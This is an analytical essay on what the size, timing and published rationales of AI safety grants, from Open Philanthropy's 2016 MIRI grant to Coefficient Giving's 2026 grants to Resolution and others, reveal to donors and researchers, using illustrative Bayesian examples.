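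Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, decided to donate to MIRI at the end of 2016, although he shared some of Open Philanthropy's doubts. He thought the comparison with a graduate student was unfair because stating a new problem precisely can be harder than solving it. Steinhardt, one of the advisers, replied that the reviewers had considered this, and pointed to passages where they questioned whether MIRI's definitions suited the problem. Cotton-Barratt accepted that the reviews had paid more attention to theory-building than he had realised. This exchange was possible only because Open Philanthropy had published the reviews with its decision.

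Open Philanthropy's mixed review may have influenced other donors more. MIRI's annual fundraiser opened on 16 September 2016, ten days after it announced the grant. With four days left, it had raised about $384,000, which Soares estimated was 35% to 60% of what he would have expected from earlier years. He worried that donors expected Open Philanthropy to take over MIRI's funding, or thought it wanted them to give less. Lewis suspected that the review had made supporters less enthusiastic, but also suggested that some were waiting to see whether others would give first.

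The fundraiser raised $589,248 from 251 donors. MIRI (2016) reported that this was $160,000 below its target, and that gifts in November and December made up the difference. Cotton-Barratt donated and cited the shortfall as a reason. MIRI had run only one fundraiser that year instead of several, so the comparison with earlier years is less reliable. Nobody knows how much donors would have given without the grant, so these figures cannot show whether the review discouraged them or whether they thought MIRI needed their money less.

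### The 2017 renewal

Open Philanthropy had said in 2016 that there was a strong chance it would renew the grant the following year, and Dewey had told donors to expect the same amount. Donors would therefore have learned little from a renewal at $500,000. In October 2017, Open Philanthropy instead gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years, or $1.25 million a year.

The main reason was logical induction, which MIRI had since written up. This method assigns probabilities to unproved mathematical statements using the prices in a hypothetical market, where traders bet on whether each statement is true. The prices must be set so that no trader in a broad class can keep exploiting them for profit. Many other desirable properties follow from this requirement.

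Open Philanthropy had received a very positive review of this work from a machine learning researcher who was interested in AI safety and whom others in the field regarded as outstanding. It had not previously found anyone similarly qualified who was as enthusiastic about MIRI's research. Most of its advisers' opinions and arguments still left it sceptical, but it now had a much stronger case that the research had a "nontrivial chance of turning out to be extremely valuable".

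How much weight one such review deserves depends on how many people the funder asked. With the invented rates from earlier, a favourable review raises a neutral reader's confidence to 67% if the funder asked only one person. If the funder asked ten independent reviewers and only one was favourable, the reader's confidence should instead fall to 41%. Open Philanthropy's 2017 explanation did not include how many people it had asked. When a reader later asked for more detail, Open Philanthropy replied that it did not have permission to share the reviewer's identity or reasoning. Donors therefore had less information to check a grant seven and a half times as large as the first.

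The funder also gave a reason unrelated to MIRI's work. In 2016 it had worried that a large grant would look like a stronger endorsement than it intended, partly because it had made few grants in AI safety. By 2017 it had made several more and was less concerned that a larger sum would "signal an outsized endorsement of MIRI's approach". Readers may take a large grant as a sign of the funder's favourite agenda when it is one of only a few, but they are less likely to do so when it is one of many. The additional grants therefore made it easier to give MIRI more money, even though the advisers' doubts remained.

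The size of the grant depended in large part on MIRI's budget. According to MIRI's *A major grant from the Open Philanthropy Project*, $1.25 million was half of a conservative estimate of what MIRI could usefully spend each year. Open Philanthropy usually preferred not to supply more than half of an organisation's funding, and it made the increase conditional on MIRI raising the other half elsewhere. Even with the same opinion of MIRI, Open Philanthropy would have given less if MIRI had planned to spend less or had found fewer other donors.

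### Bets on the next verdict

Lewis had taken the 2016 review as strong evidence against MIRI. He cited its criticisms and pointed out that Open Philanthropy had given $1.1 million to the Future of Life Institute and $5.5 million to a new AI safety centre at Berkeley. He then made bets with two people who were more optimistic.

Lewis bet Shulman $1,000 at even odds that Open Philanthropy's next review would not judge MIRI's research more favourably. The loser would pay the winner's chosen charity. Lewis also bet Ben Pace that over the next two years Open Philanthropy would report neither greater confidence in MIRI's impact nor a larger grant. Lewis lost both bets when the grant was renewed in 2017, only four months into the bet with Pace. Shulman chose MIRI as his charity.

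Lewis took the result as evidence that MIRI was doing better than he had thought. This is an unusually clear record of a signal effect, because he had said in advance whose judgement would count and changed his mind when that judgement changed. He had good reason to trust Open Philanthropy's assessment over his own, since it had commissioned far more expert review than an individual donor could. But most of the new evidence behind the renewal was one anonymous opinion that he had not seen.

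The bets were also about the funder's opinion, which someone could predict without knowing whether the research was good. Shulman had argued to Beckstead that the first grant should have been larger, so he knew something about the debate over it. When another forum user congratulated Pace on beating the grantmakers, Pace answered that he had chosen to trust different experts, MIRI's own researchers. He also doubted that he had beaten the grantmakers, because Beckstead had publicly recommended donating to MIRI in 2016.

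Beckstead had written then that his views on AI risk had moved closer to Yudkowsky's and that he would not be surprised if they moved further. By Bayes' rule, a person who expects future evidence to raise their estimate should raise it immediately. A funder's grants can still lag behind one officer's opinion, because the officer must persuade colleagues. Donors could find a hint of the increase in Beckstead's comments ten months before it happened, but not in the grant amount, which was still $500,000.

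### Grants decided by committee

Open Philanthropy used a different procedure for its next two grants. A committee of staff and outside advisers considered several large organisations together. Each member proposed how to divide a fixed budget among the organisations, with the option to save some of it, and Open Philanthropy averaged the proposals. Its *Committee for Effective Altruism Support* explains that the funder had struggled to decide how much to give and hoped that involving more people would make its judgements less idiosyncratic. Open Philanthropy used the committee until February 2022.

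| Awarded | Amount | Period | Published basis for the amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2016 | $500,000 | 1 year | The figure that best signalled the funder's attitude |
| October 2017 | $3,750,000 | 3 years | About half of MIRI's annual budget |
| February 2019, increased in November | $2,652,500 | 2 years | Average of committee members' proposals |
| February 2020 | $7,703,750 | 2 years | Average of committee members' proposals |

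The four grants total $14.6 million. This excludes money for narrower purposes, such as $150,000 for retraining programmers (Longterm Wiki, *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*). It also excludes $50,000 that went through MIRI in November 2020 to a separate group studying AI strategy (Good Ventures, *AI Impacts*, 2020).

When a grant is the average of what committee members propose, its size doesn't show how much they disagreed. If ten members each propose $4 million, the grant is $4 million, but it is also $4 million if five propose $8 million and five propose nothing. The same amount could mean that everyone thinks the organisation deserves moderate support or that half the committee would not fund it at all. The amount also depends on the size of the shared budget and on which other organisations are competing for it.

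Open Philanthropy's explanations of its MIRI grants became much shorter, as its rationales generally did. In 2019 it wrote that it saw the basic advantages and disadvantages of supporting MIRI much as before, and that the committee had set the amount. In 2020 it repeated this almost word for word for a grant nearly three times as large, without explaining why the amount had increased.

Open Philanthropy noted that individual donors sometimes seemed to think it had investigated organisations more deeply than it had, and it hoped that describing the committee's limitations would correct this impression. A donor who remembered the 2016 review could easily have assumed that a grant fifteen times as large had involved at least as much work.

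### What the amount showed without the text

Someone who knew only the four grant amounts would probably overestimate how much Open Philanthropy's opinion of MIRI had improved. The funder's annual support rose nearly ninefold, from $500,000 in 2016 to $4.38 million for 2020 and 2021, including money left from the 2019 grant. But the first grant covered about a quarter of a $2 million budget, and MIRI (2020) put the later support at roughly 60% of its predicted budgets, so the funder's share rose about 2.4 times. The rest of the increase came from MIRI's budget, which grew to about 3.7 times its earlier size, partly with Open Philanthropy's help.

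The share of MIRI's budget that Open Philanthropy covered is more informative than the dollar amount, but it is still hard to interpret. In 2020 it exceeded the funder's usual limit of half, and Open Philanthropy published no reason for the exception. The larger share could reflect greater enthusiasm for MIRI, less concern about MIRI's dependence on one funder, or just the averaging of the committee's proposals.

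Published sources give different amounts for the 2020 grant. Ben Delo, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency exchange BitMEX, was originally going to supply $1.46 million of the $7.7 million total. Good Ventures' *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2020) lists only the $6.24 million from Open Philanthropy's main funders, which is 19% less than the total. Open Philanthropy later ended its partnership with Delo, but other funders replaced his share, so MIRI received the same amount.

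The grant amounts could not show how likely the funder thought agent foundations was to work. In 2017, before the renewal, Dewey put about a 20% chance on the central part of the agenda significantly helping researchers to build aligned AI, if they developed it fully and did little other alignment research. He lowered this to 10% after considering other approaches, particularly training AI systems to reason in ways that humans approve of. He still wanted Open Philanthropy to support some of the work, because few other funders would and he thought a 10% chance of success was worth paying for. But he thought MIRI was already about the right size for this purpose, and he was ambivalent about helping it expand. The renewal later that year raised Open Philanthropy's annual support to two and a half times the earlier amount.

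Anyone who took a grant as a sign that the funder thought the agenda would probably succeed would have been badly wrong about Dewey's view. Open Philanthropy also told MIRI and its donors in writing what could change its mind. In 2016 it said that renewal after two years would probably require a stronger case for the agenda's relevance, impressive results from the machine learning work or some other new benefit. Researchers could respond to those conditions with better evidence, but a $500,000 entry on a public list would not have shown them what to improve.

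### MIRI's turn to policy

In January 2024 MIRI announced that its top priority would be public communication and policy instead of technical research. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) explained that MIRI had become more pessimistic about anyone solving the alignment problem in time, and relatively more hopeful that governments could agree to a long halt to developing the most advanced AI. When Roko, a forum user, asked what MIRI was doing in December 2024, a member of its communications team replied that it still did some alignment research, but much less than before.

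The two years covered by the 2020 grant had ended well before the announcement, but this does not show that a lack of money caused the change. Although an organisation might prefer not to give funding as its reason, MIRI (2024) reported at the end of that year that it had reserves for about two years, so it could probably have kept paying researchers for a while. The change also does not prove that Open Philanthropy's reviewers were right in 2016. They had doubted that agent foundations was as promising as other alignment research, while MIRI had concluded that no approach in the field was likely to succeed soon enough.

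## Large grants and renewals since 2025

In July 2026, Resolution, an alignment organisation that had launched the month before, announced $160 million in funding from Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy's largest grant to MIRI had been $7.7 million.

### What a large grant or a renewal adds

Outside observers can usually learn more from a large grant because the funder gives up more to make it. $160 million would pay for nearly 90 grants at Coefficient's 2025 average of about $1.8 million. A funder might give a new group $100,000 to test an idea, expecting most such ideas to fail, but it cannot afford many failures at $160 million.

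Suppose, with invented rates, that a funder makes small grants to 70% of good agendas and 30% of bad ones, but large grants to only 30% of good ones and 5% of bad ones. Someone who was 50% confident that an agenda is good would become 70% confident after seeing it get a small grant, and 86% confident after a large one. The size of the grant adds this extra evidence only if the funder gives more when it is more confident, rather than when an agenda costs more.

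A funder deciding on a renewal has also seen what the recipient did with the first grant. If the funder renews 90% of its grants to good agendas and 60% of its grants to bad ones, an outsider who was 70% confident that an agenda was good should be 78% confident after a renewal. If it renews 80% of its grants to bad agendas, the outsider's confidence should rise only to 72%. An outsider therefore needs to know how often the funder refuses to renew.

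### The grant to Resolution

Resolution launched as Sequent and changed its name two weeks later. Its founders came from the alignment team at the UK AI Security Institute and from Timaeus, a nonprofit that applies singular learning theory, a mathematical theory of learning, to neural networks. Before anyone trains a superintelligent system, they want stronger reasons to expect it to be safe. These reasons could come from better theories of how networks learn and from proofs that a training method makes unsafe behaviour rare, given enough training and data. Resolution hopes to prove this under simplifying assumptions, though it does not expect to prove it for real neural networks. It then hopes to bring actual training as close to those assumptions as possible, with AI agents doing much of the mathematics and experimentation.

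Coefficient Giving described the recipient in broad terms, as a new organisation "scaling rigorous alignment research" and led by Geoffrey Irving, previously the UK institute's chief scientist. The organisation describes its work as a portfolio of bets, all of which could fail, and its final list of research areas depends on which directors it recruits. The grant is therefore only weak evidence that Coefficient prefers any one area, such as singular learning theory, to the others in the portfolio.

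According to Resolution, the grant consists of a $108 million base and $52 million that depends on hiring success and computing needs. Coefficient is the only funder for now. The base includes a small budget for grants to outside researchers and shared infrastructure, so Resolution will also become a minor funder. Neither organisation's announcement gives the number of years the money should last.

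Unusually, this grant can be compared with a public fundraising target. In its launch post, Resolution set an initial goal of raising $100 million to $150 million. The grant's base amount is near the bottom of that range, and the full amount is above the top. But Coefficient confirmed the grant six weeks after their first conversation, so the two must have been talking by the end of May, before the launch. The founders may already have had some idea of what Coefficient would pay when they published the goal.

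Neither condition on the $52 million concerns research results. If Coefficient pays it, outsiders will learn that Resolution found staff and a use for more computing, but not whether its theories worked. The base grant also pays for the salaries that attract recruits, so any success in hiring will be partly due to the grant itself.

A large grant from one funder reflects only that funder's judgement. FAR.AI raised $30 million from several funders in 2025, and their agreement could be better evidence than a larger grant from one of them, provided they decided independently. Resolution plans to seek other funders once it has shown that partly automated research works, and those funders' decisions could add new evidence if they wait for the results.

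### Reactions and recruitment

Resolution used the grant announcement to recruit. It told theorists and engineers that the money would help make "the race between rigor and danger a fair(er) fight". It promised plenty of computing power and pay well above nonprofit and academic norms, though without equity to match the leading AI companies. It also presented the six-week decision as a sign that funders could now move quickly, and said much more philanthropic money might follow. A reader could apply because of the salary or because Coefficient's backing made the plan more credible.

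Some of the attention came before the grant. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, covered the launch in *Import AI 461* in June, and Irving announced the first hiring round about two weeks after the launch, before the grant was public. In July, Pirate Wires (2026) reported the full $160 million as a commitment and said it was about four times Elon Musk's original donations to OpenAI.

Resolution has since recruited a five-person agent foundations team, which plans to continue in the spirit of MIRI's agent foundations team. Gillen says in *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team* that one reason for joining was to try to speed up the research with AI. Gillen also thinks that delaying superintelligence is generally a higher priority than technical safety work, and does not want the team's move to count as "a moral or technical endorsement" of everything else at Resolution. The move therefore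 does not show that all five researchers favor automated alignment research.

Coefficient's money now supports an agenda that Open Philanthropy's advisers doubted in 2016, but this doesn't show that the funder has changed its mind. Its announcement does not mention agent foundations, and Resolution gives its research directors substantial freedom over direction and hiring.

The founders also acknowledged that Resolution could hurt the rest of the field. Experienced researchers are scarce, and Resolution may recruit people who would otherwise have started or joined other groups. It did not initially plan to hire people who needed substantial mentoring, but Gillen's team intends to take interns and junior researchers later.

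### Timaeus from 2023 to 2026

Timaeus began with a proposal for a six-month test of developmental interpretability, which studies how structure forms inside a network during training. Funders appear to have endorsed it more strongly over time, although the published funding amounts are not all consistent.

| Date | Funder | Amount | What differs or is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Four Manifund regrantors | $143,200 | An early Manifund update listed $112,000 |
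| Late 2023 | Survival and Flourishing Fund | $455,000 | |
| 2024 | Donors on Manifund | $80,680 | Timaeus had asked for $670,000 |
| January 2025 | Open Philanthropy | $1,557,000 | Manifund reports $2 million and $1.5 million for 2025 |
| July 2026 | Coefficient, to Resolution | $160 million | $52 million is conditional |

The first difference is probably due to timing. Manifund (2023) gave the lower figure in an update soon after the project appeared, and Richardson's *Reviewing AI safety regranting* gave the total later. The 2025 figures are harder to reconcile. Good Ventures' *Timaeus — Operating Expenses* lists two grants totaling $1,557,000. These may be the $1.5 million that Manifund reports, which would make the $2 million a later grant, but Manifund gives no exact dates.

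The 2024 row does not fit a pattern of growing enthusiasm, because Timaeus received only 12% of what it had requested on Manifund. In *Final update and close-out (August 2026)* (2026), published on Manifund, Timaeus reports that it did not try to complete all four proposed projects and that other funders, including the UK AI Security Institute, covered the remaining costs. That appeal alone gave no reason to expect that Timaeus would help found the recipient of Coefficient's largest AI safety grant two years later.

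Manifund (2025) says that early public comments by two regrantors, Evan Hubinger and Ryan Kidd, "likely helped" Timaeus raise more from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. This is plausible, since the fund's evaluators could read the comments. But Timaeus had already applied to the fund when it posted its proposal on Manifund, so the comments cannot have prompted the application. The evaluators may also have liked the project for the same reasons as the regrantors. Manifund is praising its own programme, and it quotes no evaluator who says the comments were persuasive.

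Manifund (2026) later calculated what the first grant would have returned as an investment. It credited Timaeus with 20% of the Resolution grant, or $32 million, and divided this by the $599,700 Timaeus raised in 2023 to get a 53-fold return. At that rate, the regrantors' $143,000 would be worth $7.6 million, more than the $5.2 million Manifund had budgeted for all its regranting up to then.

This conclusion is sensitive to its assumptions. The stake is worth less than $5.2 million if Timaeus deserves less than about 14% of the credit, and slightly less than $5.2 million if Timaeus is credited with 20% of only the unconditional $108 million rather than 20% of the full amount. The method also values early grants by what a later funder paid, so the return would be just as high even if Coefficient had made a mistake.

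Manifund picked the example of Timaeus after the Resolution grant had made it look exceptional. When fundraising for its 2026 programme, Manifund (2026) argued that "looking at a few successes can prove the value of our program". But if a funder made 100 early grants that had no effect on later funding, and five recipients won large grants anyway, the funder could still cite five successes like Timaeus. To find out whether the early grants helped, we would need to compare all 100 recipients with similar applicants who were turned down.

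The evidence for a resource effect is better. Jesse Hoogland, a founder of Timaeus, said the first grant let the group start its research months earlier.

### Redwood Research and Epoch AI

Coefficient also reported two large grants to organisations it already knew well. Its grantmakers recommended more than $70 million over two years for one of them, Redwood Research, a technical AI safety laboratory. Open Philanthropy first funded Redwood in 2021, with four grants totalling $9.42 million, and in 2022 gave it $10.7 million over 18 months. The new grant is at least $35 million a year, about five times the 2022 rate.

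*AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) instead reported that Redwood was running on a $36 million grant. That is close to one year's share of the larger sum, but it could be a separate grant. Comparisons between Redwood and other groups therefore depend on which figure is used and how long a period it covers.

Coefficient renewed its support for Epoch AI, which collects data on AI progress, with $68 million over three years. Per year, that is eleven times the grant listed in Longterm Wiki's *Epoch AI — General Support (2025)*, which was $4.13 million over two years in February 2025. But Coefficient said the renewal was more than double its previous four years of support, so that support could have totalled as much as $34 million, and the yearly rate may have risen only about 2.7 times. Epoch is also roughly tripling its capacity, so much of the increase pays for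 a larger organisation. Since Epoch's data can be useful to people with very different views on alignment, it is hard to infer from the renewal which agenda Coefficient prefers.

Coefficient said it was especially proud of cases in which its staff had encouraged recipients to bring bigger plans, and gave Redwood and Epoch as examples. The funder had therefore helped to enlarge the $70 million request, rather than simply being convinced to grant it.

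### Faster decisions

Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 in 2016, after one of the funder's officers had spent about 100 hours on MIRI's agenda. In 2026 Coefficient approved an initial $10 million for the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman 12 days after their first conversation. Tsimerman, who had won the Fields Medal in July, is the scientific director of the new Mathematical AI Safety Institute. Hemmadi (2026) reports in *Fields-winning Canadian math researcher launches AI safety institute* that the institute will bring up to 30 mathematics faculty to the San Francisco Bay Area for a semester to learn from AI researchers.

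The institute had no results for Coefficient to examine. Its first full research semester begins in January 2027, according to Be Giant's *Canada’s star mathematician races to help establish safe superintelligence*. The grant is therefore mostly evidence of what Coefficient thinks of Tsimerman and of drawing top mathematicians into the field.

A large grant no longer implies a long investigation in calendar time, though the work behind it may still be substantial. Two people working full time could put in more than 100 hours in 12 days, and Coefficient has not published how many hours its staff spent. A funder may also know an applicant long before they discuss a particular grant. Coefficient had been funding Timaeus for well over a year when it considered Resolution.

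Coefficient shortened its investigations partly so that each grantmaker could handle more grants. It also cut approval steps, leaving one sign-off besides the investigator's. Requiring fewer approvals makes each grant weaker evidence that an agenda is good, but lets the funder back more good agendas. Suppose each staff member independently approves 70% of good agendas and 30% of bad ones, and an onlooker is initially 50% confident that an agenda is good. A grant that needed three approvals would raise that confidence to 93%, and one that needed two would raise it to 84%. With two approvals, though, the funder would back 49% of good agendas instead of 34%. Real colleagues share information and influence each other, so removing one approval would probably weaken the evidence less than this.

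The Resolution grant was far from typical, and Coefficient has not said how many people approved it. A fast decision could be a good sign, because Coefficient says it removed delays especially for grants "clearly above our bar". But it also says it is hurrying because transformative AI may arrive within a few years, so an outsider who knows only that a decision took 12 days cannot tell whether the case was unusually clear or Coefficient was unusually rushed.

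### Other reasons for larger grants

Several of the reasons Coefficient gives for its larger grants have little to do with the merits of a particular agenda. One is that transformative AI may come soon, which would make money spent now worth more than money that arrives in two years, because organisations need time to hire and plan. Coefficient also wants organisations to be ready for new donors, so it may give a group a large grant partly to prepare it to use those donors' money later. Its chief executive, Alexander Berger, expects AI wealth to add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy, though Stan notes that this projection depends on Anthropic and OpenAI completing their stock market listings.

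Computing has become a major cost. In October 2026 Resolution reported that its AI agents had written a machine-checkable proof of a difficult theorem in geometry. The work took about a week and an estimated $135,000 in model usage, according to Clark (2026) in *Import AI 478*. One researcher directing projects of that size all year would spend about $7 million. The $108 million base would cover 15 such researchers for a year, excluding salaries. A funder that thought equally well of an agenda needing only a few mathematicians and little computing could give it a hundredth as much.

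Coefficient is also giving more in fields unrelated to AI, including global health and farm animal welfare. In 2026 it increased its support for GiveWell, which recommends global health charities, to $175 million. GiveWell welcomed donors who were "signaling that they trust us to help in the years ahead". The increase may reflect that trust, but a larger grant is weaker evidence that a funder's opinion of one recipient has improved when the funder is giving more in nearly every field.

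Most of the grants above $20 million that Coefficient has ever made for AI, biosecurity and related risks date from 2026. A $10 million grant would have been 6% of Coefficient's 2024 commitments to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding, but it is at most 1% of the total expected for 2026. A grant's share of the annual total is therefore more useful than its dollar amount for comparing grants from different years.

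## Published reasons for grants

Suppose two funders each give $1 million to a different new alignment group and publish a paragraph explaining why. The first thinks its recipient's agenda is among the most promising in the field, but worries that the team is inexperienced. The second doubts its recipient's agenda, but thinks the lead researcher is exceptional and will soon find a better one. A list of recipients and amounts would not show this difference.

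A researcher who reads the two explanations should treat them as opposite evidence about the agendas. If both funders judge 70% of agendas correctly and the researcher starts out 50% confident in each agenda, the first grant should raise that confidence to 70% and the second should lower it to 30%. A researcher who saw only the amounts, and thought both kinds of grant equally common, should stay at 50%. A student looking for a supervisor might still prefer the second group, because the second funder praised the person who would supervise them.

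A published rationale also lets readers discount reasons they don't share. Suppose a funder writes that an agenda has an 80% chance of helping if very powerful AI arrives within ten years, and a 10% chance otherwise. The funder gives that early arrival a 75% chance, so its overall estimate is 62.5%. A reader who trusts the funder's judgment of the research but gives early arrival only a 20% chance can substitute that figure and get 24%.

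### How Open Philanthropy's explanations changed

Open Philanthropy's 2016 page on MIRI described expert reviews of individual papers, but not all of the funder's long grant pages assessed the research. Open Philanthropy's *UC Berkeley Center for Human-Compatible AI* (2016) explains a grant of $5,555,550 over five years to launch a centre under Stuart Russell, co-author of a widely used AI textbook. The funder expected an academic centre to draw more researchers into AI safety and establish the subject within computer science. It also thought Russell was more focused on the risks of advanced AI than any comparably senior mainstream academic it knew of.

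On the page, the funder lists topics the centre might study, such as learning human values from text and video, but gives no opinion on any of them. Anyone who read the grant as support for value learning would have gone beyond what the funder wrote.

The page also included a forecast that readers could use to check the funder later. Open Philanthropy put a 50% chance on the centre both spending at least $2 million a year two years on and having a reasonably good reputation in the view of at least one of the funder's technical advisers. The forecast tested the centre's size and standing, both of which the grant could improve. Open Philanthropy renewed the grant in 2021 for $11,955,246, more than twice the original amount, and explained in one sentence that the money would let the centre expand its research and student training.

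In some early rationales, funders disclaimed motives that readers might have inferred from the grant. Open Philanthropy supported the Distill Prize, an award for clear explanations of machine learning. It wrote that clearer explanations could improve interpretability but that this "was not a major consideration", according to the funder's text reproduced in Longterm Wiki's *Distill Prize for Clarity in Machine Learning — General Support*. It also estimated a 60% chance that the prize would go ahead equally well without its money. Someone who saw only the grant could easily have taken it as support for interpretability.

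By 2025 the texts were much shorter. The table covers seven of that year's grants, using Good Ventures' text for Timaeus and Longterm Wiki's copies for the rest.

| Recipient | Amount | What the text explains |
|---|---|---|
| MATS Research | $23.6M | What the programme offers its participants |
| Institute for AI Policy and Strategy | $11.5M | The policy topics it covers |
| Massachusetts Institute of Technology | $3.6M | The subject and the lead researcher |
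| Timaeus | $1.6M | The method and what it might lead to |
| Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator | $1.0M | Whom the programme trains, and for what work |
| Stanford University | $0.7M | The subject and the lead researcher |
| Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative | $0.1M | Who will attend a conference, and its theme |

Each text is under 100 words, and together they cover $42 million in grants. None mentions a doubt. Only the Timaeus text includes any opinion of the research, which is that the work "could lead to valuable applications". The seven grants are not a random sample, and some fund training programmes with no single agenda to assess. But Stanford's grant was for interpretability research, and its text gives only the subject of that research and the name of the professor leading it.

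Open Philanthropy wrote that it gave Leap Labs $230,000 for interpretability research "primarily based on the recommendation of an external technical advisor", according to Longterm Wiki's *Leap Labs — Interpretability Research*. Even this short explanation shows that the grant mostly reflects one outsider's opinion. If the same adviser had recommended Leap Labs to a second funder, the two grants together would reflect little more independent judgment than one.

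### Why the funder published less

Ten days after the MIRI grant became public, Open Philanthropy co-founder Holden Karnofsky announced that the organization had stopped writing in detail about every grant (*Update on How We're Thinking About Openness and Information Sharing*, 2016). It would still explain many grants, particularly those that best represented its thinking, but for most of the others it would list only the date, amount, recipient and general field.

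One reason for publishing less was the time it took. Karnofsky had spent more than 70 hours on two posts about the risks of advanced AI, and they still gave only a broad outline of the funder's thinking. He also thought publishing had become less useful. The full case for a grant was too complicated to publish, so general readers offered few useful criticisms and the funder got most of its feedback from specialists. Publishing could also let opponents of a recipient's policy work anticipate the recipient's plans, expose staff to harassment, or make the funder look alarmist about technology.

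Recipients sometimes objected too. Open Philanthropy's *Why We Don't Write in Detail About Every Grant*, a page from before the change, gives a recipient's discomfort as one reason for writing very little. The funder wanted to do this without the short page "standing out as extremely unusual". Suppose recipients object to 5% of write-ups, and the funder shortens another 5% to save time. Half of all short pages then conceal an objection, so readers have good reason to be suspicious of them. If 90% of pages are short, only one in 18 conceals an objection. Making short pages normal protects those recipients, but readers can no longer tell which grants had a problem.

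In its essay on "hits-based" giving, Open Philanthropy said it was willing to back work with more than a 90% chance of failure if success would be valuable enough. It feared that publishing its reasons for grants would lead staff to avoid such work when the case for it was too complicated to write up. Neglected ideas are often hard to explain to outsiders, which may be why other funders neglect them. Requiring a convincing public defence of every grant could therefore push money towards ideas that are already popular.

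Open Philanthropy staff recommended grants in internal documents, which other staff later rewrote for the public. This protected candour inside the organisation but made the public text a less direct record of the decision. Berkeley staff also reviewed the pages for both grants to Russell's centre before publication. The absence of criticism on a page therefore doesn't show that the funder had none. In August 2017 the funder also stopped writing publicly about its staff's personal relationships with recipients, so readers can no longer take friendships into account as they could with the 2016 MIRI page.

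Other kinds of foundations face the same conflict. The MacArthur Foundation's *Information Sharing* commits it to openness about its grants but also to "zones of confidentiality for planning and deliberations". Open Philanthropy was unusual mainly in how much it once published. Coefficient Giving's *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025) says that the organization used to publish notes from nearly every conversation with experts, but that this "radical transparency didn't scale well". Its new website also replaced the single grants database with separate lists of featured grants for each fund.

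The argument from scale is weaker for money than for staff time. Suppose each explanation took 35 hours, half of what Karnofsky spent on his two posts. Explaining the 232 grants Coefficient lists for 2025 would then take about 8,100 hours, or four people working full time for a year. If each person cost $250,000 a year, the total would be about a quarter of 1% of the $409 million on Coefficient's lists. According to MATS's fellowship page, Coefficient's grantmakers still prepare write-ups as part of their investigations, so public explanations could start from those. But only the grantmakers know which details are accurate and safe to publish, and checking the public texts would leave them less time for other grants.

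### What other funders publish

The Long-Term Future Fund also became less open about its grants. In 2019 its managers published long payout reports with their reasons for individual grants, but they later stopped. In *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund*, the departing chair wrote that the wider community had "fairly little insight into the fund's current operations".

EA Funds has promised that the successor, the Transformative AI Fund, will report every quarter, starting before the end of 2026. The reports are to explain a representative selection of grants and to include private grants in the totals. If the fund keeps this promise, readers will learn what kinds of reasons it acts on, but they may not find the reason for a particular grant.

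Manifund publishes reasons as signed comments from the individuals who chose the grants. Its *Where regrantors give* lists 25 backers for the eight projects that received the most from its 2025 programme, and 19 of them left a comment. Those 19 supplied about 94% of the $1.1 million. The comments are often only a few sentences long, but they show how differently people can come to fund the same project. Five regrantors gave $365,000 to Forethought, which studies how society should handle the arrival of superintelligent AI. Neel Nanda gave $200,000 and wrote that he had asked Forethought to apply. Ethan Perez gave $100,000 because its work had changed what he and some of his collaborators studied. Two of the five gave no reason.

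In some comments, grantmakers disclose that they relied partly on other people's judgement. Joel Becker gave $150,000 to Lyptus Research, a young safety group in Sydney, and described his view as "extremely heavily influenced by colleagues". Thomas Larsen backed a project on how AI systems might coordinate without communicating, after several people he trusted gave it good references.

Founders Pledge, which helps entrepreneurs give to charity, also explains individual AI grants. For a $63,000 grant to the EvalEval Coalition, it wrote that the coalition had built a common format for AI test results and that CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, had adopted the format. Readers can check that claim without relying on the funder's judgment. Longview Philanthropy restricts its explanations much more. Its *Frontier AI Fund* offers the fund's first report, covering 18 recipients, to people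 considering donating more than $100,000, a condition that few researchers deciding what to work on will meet.

An independent evaluator could make published reasons less necessary by examining confidential files and reporting whether a funder's decisions were sound. Giving What We Can, which advises donors, evaluates grantmakers. *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* reports that the organization approached eight grantmakers in 2026 but found only one available and ready, a fund for nuclear weapons policy. Giving What We Can plans further evaluations in early 2027, including one of the Transformative AI Fund.

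### When readers have only the amount

The main objection to funders not publishing their reasons is that people will interpret a grant anyway. If they know only the amount, many will assume that more money means more approval of the agenda. Open Philanthropy worried about this when it chose the size of its first grant to MIRI.

According to Karnofsky, the funder would usually delay listing a grant if even its name and amount were likely to be seriously misunderstood and the reasons for it would take a long time to explain. The delay avoids a misleading entry but leaves researchers with an incomplete picture of what the funder supports.

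A rationale can prevent most of the confusion without being exhaustive. Under the more modest standard in the essay on hits-based giving, readers should be able to see the main advantages and disadvantages, the key premises, the process, and how they could reach a confident opinion themselves. A funder could meet this standard in four sentences. For example, it could say that an agenda has a one in ten chance of working but would be very valuable if it did, and that this assumes future systems will resemble today's. It could add that two advisers read the main papers and one was unconvinced, and that a failure to reproduce the results on larger models would change its mind. The seven texts from 2025 contain almost none of this information.

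### Whether reasons reduce copying

Published reasons can prevent an information cascade because they show later funders the evidence behind earlier decisions. In the earlier sequence of funders, whose private evidence was right 60% of the time, the third followed two unexplained grants even when its own evidence was unfavourable. If the second funder had explained that its own evidence was unfavourable and that its decision was close to a coin toss, the third would have known of two unfavourable pieces of evidence and one favourable piece. Its confidence should then be 40%, and it should decline. If the second funder had instead reported favourable evidence, the third should be 60% confident and make the grant. As long as every funder publishes its evidence, each has more evidence than the one before it.

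Publishing the reasons for a grant helps only if readers use them to check the funder's conclusion. In the debate over MIRI, Cotton-Barratt questioned the content of the 2016 reviews, while Lewis deferred to the 2017 renewal without being able to see the anonymous review behind it.

Published reasons can also spread a mistake that a bare list of grants would not. In the earlier example, a funder gave a 75% chance that very powerful AI would arrive within ten years. Suppose ten other funders read its rationale, adopt that forecast and investigate ten similar agendas. They may assess the research carefully and independently, but all ten grants depend on one judgement about timing. If AI takes longer, each agenda has only a 10% chance of helping. If the first funder had published only the amount, the others would have had to make their own forecasts, and some would probably have chosen differently.

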